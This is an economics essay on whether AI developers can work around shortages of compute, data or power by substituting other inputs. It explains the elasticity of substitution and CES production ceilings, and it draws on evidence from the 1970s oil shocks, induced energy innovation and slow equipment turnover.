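# Factor substitution as a way around single-input bottlenecks in AI scaling

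## Inputs, bottlenecks and how substitution is measured

If the supply of chips, training data or electric power grows more slowly than it has until now, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) may be able to sustain progress by using more of other inputs. Economists call this factor substitution. A factor is anything used in production, such as labour, machinery or fuel, and a producer who runs short of one factor can often keep output up by using more of another. Economies did this with oil after 1973, slowly at first. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how well each input replaces the others, which economists have measured since the 1930s with the elasticity of substitution.

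### The inputs

Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers measure the quality of the predictions with a number called the loss. The loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the word that actually came next, and falls as the predictions improve.

A developer can use several inputs to lower a model's loss. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, and training data are the text and exercises from which it learns. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. Research requires people and experimental compute, the operations a laboratory uses for trial runs outside the final training run. All of this computing needs chips, electricity, and memory to hold the model and supply the chips with data. Algorithms, the methods that turn the other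 inputs into a working model, are unusual because laboratories produce them from those inputs and using an algorithm does not use it up.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models two linked stages of production. In the first, researchers, AI systems and experimental compute produce better algorithms. In the second, algorithms, training compute and data produce more capable models. Either stage can have a bottleneck, an input so hard to replace that a shortage of it limits output even when the other inputs are plentiful. Human researchers could be a bottleneck if AI agents can do only some parts of research, and experimental compute could be one if more ideas are worth little without more trial runs to test them.

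AI developers have had little experience with input shortages so far. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. There are almost no figures on data spending. Power, capital and politics are among the reasons to expect more shortages. Local opposition, for example, stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

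### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

An isoquant is a curve through all the combinations of compute and data that train a model to the same loss. A developer can move along it, using less compute and more data, without making the model worse. Its slope is the amount of extra data needed to replace one unit of compute. The cheapest combination is where this amount equals the price of a unit of compute divided by the price of a unit of data, because anywhere else the developer could save money by swapping some of one input for the other.

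As developers substitute one input for another, they normally need more and more of the second to replace each unit of the first. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how quickly this rate worsens. Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, takes the definition from a 1938 book by R. G. D. Allen, where σ is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays constant. If the price of compute rises 10 percent relative to data and σ is 0.5, developers aiming for the same loss will use about 5 percent less compute per unit of data. The inverse, 1/σ, measures the effect of a shortage on relative prices. At σ = 0.5, a 1 percent fall in compute relative to data raises the relative price of compute by 2 percent.

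Two inputs are gross substitutes when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1, and plenty of one then makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are gross complements, and the scarce input eventually caps output.

### The CES formula and its ceiling

Getting from σ to a forecast of output takes a formula. The usual choice is the CES production function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it to economics in 1961, according to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, though Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, lists a few uses from the 1950s. For a plentiful input X and a scarce input Z, output Y is

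Y = [a·X^ρ + b·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where a + b = 1 and σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The weights a and b set how much each input counts, and ρ sets how sharply the isoquants curve. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. The scarcer input limits output, and more of the other adds nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, X^a·Z^b, in which every doubling of X multiplies output by the same factor. When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is a·X + b·Z.

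Suppose the weights are equal, Z stays at 1, and X rises from 1. Output starts at 1 in every row of the table.

| σ | X = 3 | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.68 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.73 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 | none |
| 2 | 1.87 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 266 | none |
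| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 | none |

A hundred times as much X therefore doubles output at σ = 0.5, near enough, and multiplies it by 30 at σ = 2. The ceiling comes from the sign of ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a growing X raised to a negative power shrinks toward zero. Only the term in Z remains, and output approaches

(1/b)^(σ/(1 − σ)) · Z.

That is finite for every σ below 1, and only more Z can raise it. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive and the term in X grows without limit.

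A ceiling can still be a long way off. At σ = 0.83 and equal weights, the ceiling is 32, and reaching even half of it requires about 14,000 times as much X. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this curve for AI research, with compute fixed and AI labour growing. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the same σ for compute and data, because a model with a fixed stock of data keeps some error however much compute is used. That argument supports a σ below 1, but the specific value of 0.83 is the paper's assumption. The ceiling is very sensitive to this value and would be 512 at σ = 0.9.

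The weight b matters as much as σ. If both inputs are measured in units of today's supply and developers minimise cost, b is the scarce input's share of today's costs. With σ at 0.5 and the scarce input fixed at today's supply, adding more of the other inputs can raise output to at most five times today's level if the scarce input accounts for 20 percent of costs, and to at most 1.25 times if it accounts for 80 percent.

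Cost shares also change as an input becomes scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a developer who minimises costs under constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of it. In the example with X at 100, the scarce input takes 99 percent of costs at σ = 0.5, so another 1 percent of X adds about 0.01 percent to output. At σ = 2, the scarce input's share has fallen to 9 percent. A share that rises as the input becomes scarcer is therefore a sign of gross complements, which an outsider could in principle detect from company accounts.

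Output is a poor early guide to σ, because different values of σ at first give similar results. At X = 3, the table shows output of 1.50 at σ = 0.5 and 1.87 at σ = 2. Richard Nelson made much the same point in 1965 about the American economy, where capital had grown about 3 percent a year faster than the labour force between 1947 and 1960. By Nerlove's account, assuming a σ of 0.5 instead of 1 changes the predicted growth rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year. For the same reason, years in which chips, staff and algorithms all grew together are weak evidence about what would happen if one of them stalled.

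### When σ is not constant

CES assumes a constant σ for convenience. Hamermesh describes two other formulas, the generalized Leontief and the translog, in which σ changes with prices or quantities, and recommends them over CES even for work with only two inputs. In one simple case of the generalized Leontief, σ is close to 1 when an input is cheap relative to the other, 0.75 when the two prices are equal, and falls toward 0.5 as the input becomes more expensive. In that case, each unit of output needs a fixed minimum of the input, and substitution gets harder as the producer approaches that minimum.

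A single estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is reliable only near the mix of inputs where it was measured. If a laboratory can make up for 10 percent less data by cleaning the data it has, that is little evidence about whether it could manage with 99 percent less. Output could still hit a ceiling far from today's mix even if σ is above 1 near it. An estimate below 1 establishes a ceiling only if σ stays below 1 as the inputs grow more unequal.

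Estimates of σ also depend on how much of the economy they cover. Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, put the σ between capital and labour at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 inside individual American factories, and at 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The figure for the whole sector is higher because customers respond to prices. When wages rise, goods from factories that use little labour become relatively cheaper and buyers move toward them, so the sector uses less labour even if no factory changes its methods. This accounted for roughly a third of the substitution they found. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even production units that each use inputs in fixed proportions can add up to a Cobb-Douglas economy. A σ for one training run may likewise understate the σ for an industry whose customers can switch between systems with different input needs.

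### Input-saving progress

Moving along an isoquant uses existing methods. Input-saving progress shifts the whole isoquant inward, because new techniques reduce the amount of an input needed for a given result. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency in this sense, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Their simplest benchmark is the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

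A saving of that kind can occur without trading compute for data. Substitution and new techniques are still linked through the budget, since a laboratory short of chips can hire researchers to look for methods that need fewer. But when σ is below 1, movement along an isoquant runs into the ceiling set by the scarce input, while new techniques can raise that ceiling by making each unit of the input more productive.

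Substitution and technical change are often hard to tell apart in data over time. Suppose the price of energy doubles over twenty years relative to other inputs, and the economy ends up using half as much energy relative to those inputs. This could mean that σ is 1 and technology did not change, or that engineers doubled the work each unit of energy does. In the second case, the relative price of a unit of work has not changed, so nobody had a reason to move along the isoquant, and the data fit any σ, including zero. According to Oberfield and Raval, Diamond and colleagues proved in 1978 that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot by itself be used to identify σ.

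Published estimates of σ for capital and labour vary widely. Among the studies that Oberfield and Raval list, one that assumed technical change favoured neither input found a σ of 1. Others that allowed for a bias found 0.5 to 0.9, and Thomas Piketty's estimate was 1.3 to 1.6. Nerlove complained in 1967 that slight changes in the period or the concepts gave "drastically different estimates."

To measure substitution, economists need a change in input prices that is unrelated to technology. Oberfield and Raval compared factories in places with different wages, and used local climate, among other things, to isolate wage differences that technology had not caused. Another approach is to estimate the production function together with the conditions for profit maximisation. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) found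 in simulations that this works better than relying on a single equation. Oberfield and Raval, however, conclude from the same article that the true σ is hard to recover even with strong assumptions about technical change.

Substitution in AI research is hard to measure with either approach, because computing got cheaper and algorithms improved in the same years. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the relative prices of compute and labour at four companies, and got a value above 1 with one version of their model and below 1 with another. Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure, because researchers usually calculate it as a residual, the gain in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Any mistake about the effect of compute therefore makes the figure for algorithms wrong too.

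### From price elasticities to σ

Studies of energy often report a price elasticity of demand instead of σ: the percentage change in the use of energy when its own price rises by one percent. With two inputs and constant output, converting one into the other is easy:

price elasticity = −σ × (1 − cost share).

When an input's price rises by 1 percent, its quantity relative to the other input falls by σ percent. For output to stay constant, the loss from using less of the first input must equal the gain from using more of the second, with each percentage change weighted by that input's share of costs. Together, these two conditions give the formula for the input's price elasticity. If an input makes up most of the cost, there is little of the other input to substitute toward, so its price elasticity is small for a given σ.

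This is why raw price elasticities can mislead when cost shares differ. An elasticity of −0.3 implies a σ of about 0.32 for an input with 5 percent of costs, as energy might have in a factory, but 0.75 for one with 60 percent, as compute might have in a laboratory. Hamermesh concluded from a survey of estimates that the long-run elasticity of labour demand at constant output is between 0.15 and 0.5 in absolute value. With labour at about two-thirds of costs, σ could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.5.

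For energy, the two-input formula requires treating everything else as a single input. It also requires an elasticity measured at constant output, and many are not. When an input's price rises, the product's price rises too, and customers buy less of it. Angrist's MIT lecture notes, *Labor Demand* (2024), give a fuller version that includes this effect, −σ × (1 − cost share) − (cost share × the price elasticity of demand for the product, as a positive number). Suppose compute makes up 60 percent of the cost of an AI service, σ is 0.5, and customers buy 2 percent less for each 1 percent rise in the service's price. Compute use then falls by 1.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of compute, which could suggest that compute is easy to replace. But only 0.2 percentage points of that fall come from substitution, and the other 1.2 come from customers buying less of the service.

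## How economies absorbed the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979

The best-documented attempt to work around a scarce input followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1986, the United States, Western Europe and Japan cut their use of oil while their economies grew. Economists largely agree on how much oil was saved but much less on why. High prices, government rules, new techniques, a changing mix of industries and deep recessions all contributed.

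### The two price rises

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, the Arab members of the exporters' cartel OPEC announced production cuts and an embargo on the United States. Saudi Arabia's official price rose from about $3 a barrel to almost $12 by January 1974. It rose again, from about $13 to $34 by late 1981, after the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and the start of the Iran–Iraq war in 1980. *Oil Price Shocks* (Hamilton, 2011) treats these events as the trigger for the price rises. Oil stayed expensive until early 1986, when it fell below $15.

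The overall price of energy rose less than the price of crude oil because consumers also used coal, gas and electricity. According to Hamilton (1983), the real price of energy at the end of the period was twice its 1972 level.

The shortfall in supply could be small compared with the price rise. According to History Hit's *A Short History of Oil Crises*, the Iranian revolution cut the world's oil supply by 4 percent, and the price more than doubled. Taken at face value, these figures imply a price elasticity of demand of around −0.05. However, some of the rise came from buyers who feared worse to come. Resources' *A Primer on Oil Price Shocks Past and Present* attributes much of the 1979 increase to speculative demand in a booming world economy.

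### Energy use up to 1986

For two decades after the Second World War, American energy use and output grew at about the same rate. In 1973, the country used 17,440 British thermal units (Btu) of energy per dollar of GDP, in 2000 dollars, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2008). By 1986, it used about 30 percent less per dollar, a fall of 2.7 percent a year. Over those 13 years, the economy grew by more than 40 percent, while total energy use hardly changed.

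Oil use took longer to respond. Americans used 17.3 million barrels a day in 1973 and 18.8 million in 1978. Their consumption dropped substantially only after the second shock, to 15.2 million in 1983. Western Europe used about a fifth less oil in 1985 than in 1973. Japan also used less, although its economy had grown by about half. Oil's share of Japan's energy supply fell from more than three-quarters to a little over half.

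### How users saved oil

American power companies replaced oil with coal and nuclear power, cutting oil's share of electricity generation from about 17 percent in 1973 to 4 percent in 1985. In France, nuclear power's share of electricity rose from 8 to 65 percent over the same years. Fuel switching had begun by 1974, when Americans used 3.8 percent less oil and natural gas than the year before and 2.4 percent more of all other energy.

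Switching fuels saves oil but doesn't necessarily save energy. Casey (2017), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, split the fall in American carbon emissions per dollar of GDP between 1971 and 2011 into three parts: cleaner fuels, better conversion of fuel into electricity and other usable forms, and lower use of that energy per dollar. Emissions per dollar fell by more than 60 percent, and lower energy use per dollar was almost enough by itself to produce the whole decline. Cleaner fuels contributed about 10 percent. Conversion became roughly 15 percent less efficient because the mix of energy sources changed.

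In 1975, Congress set fuel-economy standards that required each manufacturer's new cars to average 18 miles per gallon by 1978 and 27.5 by 1985. The average for new cars rose from under 16 miles per gallon in 1975 to about 27.5 in 1985. The average for all cars on the road rose much less, from about 13.4 miles per gallon in 1973 to 17.5 in 1985, partly because drivers kept their old cars.

The evidence on home insulation and appliances is more mixed. Popp (2003) reports in *Lessons From Patents* that Jaffe and Stavins (1995) found that builders put more insulation into new houses when energy prices were higher, but that installation costs mattered more. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999) followed air conditioners and water heaters through Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993. According to *Fueling the innovative process*, they found little sign that energy prices had sped up technical change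 overall, but higher prices did lead manufacturers to offer more of the efficient models they already knew how to make.

Factories responded to higher energy prices by choosing equipment that used less energy. *Energy Prices and the Adoption of Energy-Saving Technology* (Linn 2006) compared new and existing American manufacturing plants, using census records from 1963 to 1997. A new plant can choose its technology at current energy prices, while an existing plant is largely tied to earlier choices, so the difference between them measures adoption. When energy prices rose 10 percent, new plants' technology choices cut their energy demand by 1 percent. At that rate, a doubling of the price would cut it by about 7 percent. Linn concluded that adoption explains a fairly small part of the changes in energy demand in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison may understate the effect, though, because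 existing plants also bought new equipment.

Some heavy industry shrank or moved. Japan's aluminium smelters depended on expensive oil-fired electricity, and their output fell from more than a million tonnes a year in the late 1970s to about a fifth of that by 1985. Japanese manufacturers imported aluminium instead, so higher energy use in other countries offset part of Japan's energy savings.

Finally, people used less energy because they produced less. In 1974, American energy use fell by 2.3 percent and GDP by 0.5 percent. The recession reduced energy use by more than the small fall in GDP suggests, because the economy normally grew. Had GDP risen by 3 percent that year, with energy use per dollar of GDP unchanged from 1973, the country would have used 5.4 percent more energy than it did. Lost growth accounts for about two-thirds of that gap, and lower energy use per dollar accounts for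 the rest.

### Efficiency and the mix of industries

An economy's energy use per dollar of output can fall because individual industries use less energy per dollar of their own output, or because industries that need little energy grow faster than the others. Sue Wing and Eckaus (2004), in *Explaining Long-Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the U.S. Economy*, separated these effects for 35 American industries between 1958 and 1996. They calculated the yearly percentage change in each industry's energy use per dollar and in its weight in the economy, then averaged each change across industries.

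Before the 1973 oil shock, the changing mix of industries lowered energy use per dollar by 14 percent, but rising energy use per dollar within industries offset most of that reduction. After 1973, the changing mix had little lasting effect, while energy use per dollar within industries fell quickly, reaching 25 percent below its 1958 level by 1996.

Other decompositions attribute less of the decline in energy intensity to efficiency, so changes in the mix of industries could explain more of it. *United States Energy Use from 1973 to 1987* (Schipper, Howarth and Geller, 1990) reviewed every sector of the economy and attributed about three-quarters of the decline to efficiency. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, which campaigns for efficiency, estimated the share at about 60 percent for 1980 to 2014 (ACHR News, *US Energy Intensity Has Decreased by 50 Percent Since 1980*).

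These results depend on how finely the researcher divides the economy. If chemical companies shift from bulk fertiliser to medicines, a study that treats chemicals as one industry will count the change as efficiency. Sue Wing and Eckaus used only 35 industries, so they probably counted some shifts like this as efficiency. Even so, in every estimate, efficiency accounted for more than half of the decline. The next question is whether the efficiency gains came from users buying existing equipment or from engineers inventing something better.

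### Induced innovation and energy patents

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether energy prices induce innovation. The study covered 11 technologies, including solar energy, heat pumps, fuel cells and the reuse of waste heat. Popp developed the method in a longer draft, Popp (1999), which sorted patents into 22 groups. He dated each patent by its application, which is close to the time of the research, and left out patents held by foreigners or government agencies. The study sought to explain each technology's share of all successful American applications in a year. Using shares removes the effect of changes common to every field, such as a new patent law.

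Inventors respond to the prices they expect, so Popp used a weighted average of current and past energy prices in which each year counted 0.829 times as much as the year after it. Popp also measured how much useful knowledge inventors already had to build on by counting earlier patents, giving more weight to those that later inventors were more likely to cite.

In the long run, a 1 percent rise in energy prices raised energy patenting by 0.354 percent, so a doubling of prices would raise it by about 28 percent, with more than half of the effect arriving within five years. Patenting rose much faster in some fields, such as solar energy, where Americans applied for 10 patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Other fields, such as fuel cells and the continuous casting of steel, showed no such jump.

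Patenting in most of these fields also peaked in the late 1970s, before energy prices peaked in 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns. Inventors had made the easier improvements first, and later inventors were less likely to cite the newer patents. A loss of political support is a less convincing explanation, because patenting fell under Carter, when federal support for energy research was at its highest. Estimates of how prices affect patenting can be badly wrong if they don't account for how far inventors have already exhausted a field. When Popp replaced the measure of existing knowledge with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce patenting.

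Popp (2001), in *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption*, matched energy patents to 13 energy-intensive industries and estimated how much each new patent reduced their energy use. The median patent saved $14.5 million of energy over the long run, while these industries spent an average of $2.25 million on research per patent. Popp estimated that about one-third of the change in energy use after a price change came from induced innovation and two-thirds from ordinary substitution. The return on energy research may well be lower in industries where energy is a smaller cost.

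### Almost no substitution from year to year

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, divide the response very differently between substitution and new technique. They conclude that the American economy can hardly substitute other inputs for energy in the short run, and that energy-saving progress accelerated sharply when the oil shocks hit. Over longer periods, that progress replaces energy much as substitution would.

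The working paper behind the article, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), gives estimates from American data for 1949 to 2009. It treats output as a CES function of two inputs. One is fossil energy, excluding fuel for private cars. The other is a bundle of capital and labour. Each has its own level of technique, which grows over time. In competitive markets, energy's share of income (s) then fixes the level of energy-saving technique, A:

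A = (Y/E) · (s/γ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where Y is output, E is energy use and γ is a constant. Output, energy use and the share are all in the official statistics, so each possible value of σ implies a history of technique. Hassler and colleagues chose the value that makes this history as smooth as possible, on the grounds that technology does not leap or collapse from one year to the next.

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between energy and other inputs were 0.8, the exponent on energy's share of income would be −4. An oil shock that doubled this share while output and energy use stayed the same would then imply that energy-saving technique had fallen to a sixteenth of its level, and a later drop in the price of oil would imply a steep rise. The implied improvement between 1980 and 1998 is more than 50,000 percent, which is absurd. These swings disappear only when σ is below about 0.05. The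 best estimate of σ was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

With the elasticity of substitution (σ) this low, energy-saving technology improved by 0.15 percent a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.44 percent a year from 1973 to 2009. It improved fastest, at 3.69 percent a year, between 1973 and 1981, when energy prices were rising.

Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, estimated a similar σ of 0.026 without relying on smoothness. They used quarterly data and only the price changes that came from disturbances in the energy market. It therefore seems well established that a country can replace almost no energy with other inputs within a quarter or a year.

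The growth rates of "technique" can include more than new inventions. When σ is close to zero, the last term in the formula drops out and A is output per unit of energy, so anything that raises this ratio counts as technical progress, including turning down a thermostat or buying a furnace that was already on the market before 1973. Most of what Popp counted as substitution would therefore appear as technical progress in the figures of Hassler and colleagues. Both accounts can be right about how much energy users saved, and in both the saving took years, partly because equipment wears out slowly. We cannot tell from them how much of the saving required new inventions.

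Energy-saving progress may also have slowed other progress. In the 2012 estimates, each additional percentage point of growth in capital- and labour-saving technology went with 1.23 percentage points less growth in energy-saving technology. Hassler and colleagues interpret this as competition for a limited supply of researchers. In the model they built on that basis, energy and the capital-labour bundle work only in fixed proportions, and a planner divides research between the two. Consumption can keep growing even as oil runs down. But if oil is the only source of energy, energy's share of income eventually approaches one-half, about ten times the postwar average. With an alternative source such as coal or renewables, its long-run share is just under 30 percent. In Casey's more optimistic model, energy becomes ever more expensive to extract but never runs out, and its share stays constant.

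### Prices, policy and earlier trends

The main evidence that higher prices spurred energy-saving innovation is the timing. Patenting jumped within two years of the embargo, and output per unit of energy began to rise quickly around the same time. Känzig and Williamson also found that energy price shocks were crucial in spurring energy-saving progress in the 1970s.

But prices explain the later years poorly. In Hassler and colleagues' figures, energy-saving technology improved by 1.80 percent a year between 1982 and 1998, while energy prices were falling. That was half the pace of the 1970s but twelve times the pace before 1973. If prices had driven the whole change, progress should have fallen back toward its pre-1973 rate. The slow replacement of old equipment could explain several years of the faster progress, but hardly all sixteen.

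Känzig and Williamson attribute most of the remainder to improvements unrelated to energy prices. In their model, price shocks account for about a third of the variation in energy-saving technique after eight years. They suggest government programmes as one source of the other improvements, particularly Energy Star, an American efficiency label from the 1990s. The model cannot confirm this, because it only looks for whatever best explains the variation left after removing the effects of price shocks and general technical progress. Patents for green technologies follow a similar path once energy prices are taken into account, which makes it more likely that new technology contributed, but not that government was responsible for it.

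Fuel-economy standards are a clearer example of policy affecting efficiency. After the price of oil collapsed in 1986, American drivers had less reason to buy efficient cars, yet the average new car stayed at about 28 miles per gallon for the rest of the decade. The effect of the standards in the late 1970s is much harder to separate from that of petrol prices, because both pushed manufacturers to make more efficient cars. Popp reads the Sears study as showing that prices influenced the efficiency of air conditioners and water heaters more than regulation did.

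Some policies made the shortage worse. Under price controls dating from President Nixon's first term, oil from new American wells could not be sold at the price of imported oil. According to Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*, this discouraged production and contributed to the queues at petrol stations.

Part of the decline began before the embargo. Sue Wing and Eckaus's decomposition shows that the American economy was already shifting toward industries that use less energy in the 1960s, and total energy use per dollar started to fall around 1970. They trace much of the later decline to computers, communications equipment and electrical machinery, which companies bought for many reasons besides saving energy. Jorgenson and Fraumeni (1981) found that technical change increased energy use in most American industries. But their data ended in the 1970s, too early to include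 most of the inventions that followed the shocks, and Sue Wing and Eckaus suspect that Jorgenson and Fraumeni did not allow for changes in the price of each industry's output.

The evidence supports a large role for prices in starting the change and a smaller role in sustaining it. It is not enough to separate the effects of prices, policy and earlier trends precisely, because they overlapped in time and each method leaves a different part of the change unexplained.

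### The cost in recessions

The United States entered recessions in November 1973, January 1980 and July 1981. Barsky and Kilian (2004) list the event that preceded each: the October 1973 war and embargo, the Iranian revolution, and the outbreak of the Iran–Iraq war. American unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975 and 10.8 percent in late 1982. Japan's economy, which had grown rapidly for two decades, shrank by about 1 percent in 1974.

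Hamilton is the best-known proponent of the view that oil caused much of this damage. Econbrowser's *Oil shocks and economic recessions* reports that ten of the 11 American recessions after the Second World War followed or accompanied a rise in oil prices. Hamilton thinks the correlation is too strong to be a coincidence.

Barsky and Kilian dispute the usual account that events in the Middle East and decisions by OPEC drove the price of oil. According to a retrospective on 1973 in *Resources*, OPEC's total output hardly changed during the war and for some time afterwards. A worldwide boom had raised demand for oil before both shocks, and booms often end in recessions anyway. In the early 1980s, the US Federal Reserve also raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Blaming oil for all the economic output lost in these years would therefore exaggerate the effect of the shortage.

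Känzig and Williamson tried to isolate the effect of energy prices. In their model, an energy price shock lowers output and raises the general price level. After a delay, it leads to more energy-saving innovation, but it also displaces other innovation, which helps explain why output takes so long to recover.

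## Why substitution is slow at first: equipment already built

Much of the delay after the oil shocks came from furnaces, engines and machines that people had bought when energy was cheap. Owners could run this equipment less, but most of it needed the same fuel for the same work until they replaced it. The speed of substitution therefore depends on how long equipment lasts and how quickly the stock grows. AI chips are an extreme case, because developers have installed them so fast that most of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old.

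### Energy use over time and across countries

When energy prices change, a country's energy use barely responds at first. Yet countries where energy has long been expensive use far less of it than countries where it has long been cheap. *Costly capital reallocation and energy use* (Díaz, Puch and Guilló, 2004) cites studies from the mid-1970s for both findings.

Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero (2016) found the same gap in *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand*, which covers almost 2,000 estimates from 416 papers. Long-run price elasticities averaged −0.86 in studies that compared different places or users at one time and −0.45 in studies that followed changes over time.

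Part of this gap may reflect trade rather than efficiency. A country with expensive energy may import its aluminium, as Japan came to do, and use less energy without changing how it makes anything. But comparisons between countries also capture decades of adjustment, which a study of the years just after a price rise would miss.

### Two models of slow adjustment

In a 1983 model by Robert Pindyck and Julio Rotemberg, companies can change their mix of energy and capital (machines and buildings) at any time, but adjusting capital quickly is costly. Economists call this a putty-putty model because capital stays flexible after it is built. Capital and energy are strong complements in this model, even in the long run.

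The alternative is the putty-clay model, which Leif Johansen proposed in 1959 for machines and labour. A company buying a machine can choose among many designs, as if shaping putty. Once built, the machine is like fired clay, and the amount of labour needed to run it is fixed. Each year's equipment forms a vintage, suited to the prices its buyers expected.

Atkeson and Kehoe (1994), in *Putty-Clay Capital and Energy*, applied the idea to energy. A machine of type v needs 1/v units of energy, so a higher v means a more efficient machine. With k machines of that type, e units of energy and n units of labour, output is

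[min(k/v, e) · f(v)]^θ · n^(1 − θ),

where f(v) is output per unit of energy before labour is taken into account, and θ is the combined cost share of capital and energy. Energy beyond k/v is wasted, and with less than k/v some machines stand idle. Efficient machines produce more per unit of energy but less per machine, so they are worth buying only when energy is expensive enough.

In their numerical example, energy is imported and accounts for 5 percent of costs. If its price doubles, companies with existing machines pay 10 instead of 5 for energy per 100 of output, so their income after energy costs falls from 95 to 90, or by 5.3 percent. If they could refit every machine immediately, the loss would be 3.6 percent. Halving the price raises income by only 2.6 percent, because it cuts the energy bill by 2.5, whereas doubling the price adds 5.

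An owner keeps running an old machine as long as its output covers the cost of energy and labour, since the purchase price is already spent. Expensive energy alone therefore does not retire old machines quickly. In the example, the price of energy has to rise more than sixfold before any machine stands idle, or more than double if energy is 15 percent of costs.

Atkeson and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of energy use*, calculated the effect of a permanent tax that doubles the price of energy. Long-run output falls by 33 percent in the Pindyck-Rotemberg model and by 5.3 percent in the putty-clay model. Output falls more in the Pindyck-Rotemberg model because capital and energy remain strong complements, so companies that use less energy also use much less capital. In the putty-clay model, companies eventually buy machines that need less energy.

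Díaz and colleagues consider the larger loss inconsistent with the data, because countries with expensive energy do not have correspondingly low output. But they also find that energy use per unit of capital adjusts too slowly in the putty-clay model. In their own model, companies can pay to convert some existing capital to use less energy. Doubling the energy price cuts energy use by about 30 percent and long-run output by 2.6 percent.

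Data from individual factories support the idea of vintages. According to Díaz and colleagues, Mark Doms and Timothy Dunne found that American plants built between 1972 and 1983 used 12.6 percent less energy than the youngest plants in their sample, which dated from the later 1980s. Newer plants are normally more efficient, so this suggests that the high energy prices of the 1970s had a lasting effect on the equipment built then.

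### Short-run and long-run elasticities

After adjusting for differences between studies, Labandeira and colleagues estimate that the price elasticity of energy demand is −0.22 in the short run and −0.65 in the long run. If these values held for large price changes, doubling the price would cut energy use by 14 percent at first and 36 percent eventually.

These figures may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish estimates that are close to zero or have the wrong sign. Kudela, Havranek and colleagues (2026), in *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive*, corrected for this in 4,720 estimates for electricity, with data from 1934 to 2024, and got −0.16 in the short run and −0.38 in the long run. In the studies best able to isolate the effect of price, the short-run figure was −0.09 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

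The long-run figure is much less certain than the short-run one. *Price Elasticity of Electricity Revisited* (Sikl, Irsova and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis by four of the same researchers, put it at −0.30 after a similar correction. At the other extreme, *Long-Run Price Elasticities and Mechanisms* gives −2.4 for household electricity, based on unusually persistent price differences. Few price changes last long enough for people to replace most of their equipment, and many other things change in that time.

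Most of the evidence still suggests that inputs are hard to replace even in the long run. If energy is 5 percent of costs, a price elasticity of −0.65 implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.68. The true σ is probably lower, because many of the underlying estimates include the effect of customers buying less of products that became more expensive.

Better technology does not seem to have made demand more flexible. Kudela and colleagues found no upward trend in responsiveness over nine decades, and total electricity use responded least in some of the most technologically advanced settings.

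### How fast equipment turns over

The putty-clay model gives a simple formula for the speed of adjustment. If owners retire a fraction d of old equipment each year, and the total stock grows by a factor G, the share of today's equipment in the stock after t years is

[(1 − d)/G]^t.

Atkeson and Kehoe assume that 8 percent of equipment wears out each year. Suppose the stock does not grow, the price of energy doubles, and new equipment uses 36 percent less energy, in line with the long-run elasticity of −0.65. After one year, owners have replaced 8 percent of the stock, and energy use per unit of capacity has fallen by 3 percent. The reduction reaches 12 percent after five years, 21 percent after ten and 29 percent after twenty. Half of the adjustment takes a little over eight years. After the oil shocks, the average fuel economy of all American cars on the road likewise rose much more slowly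 than that of new cars.

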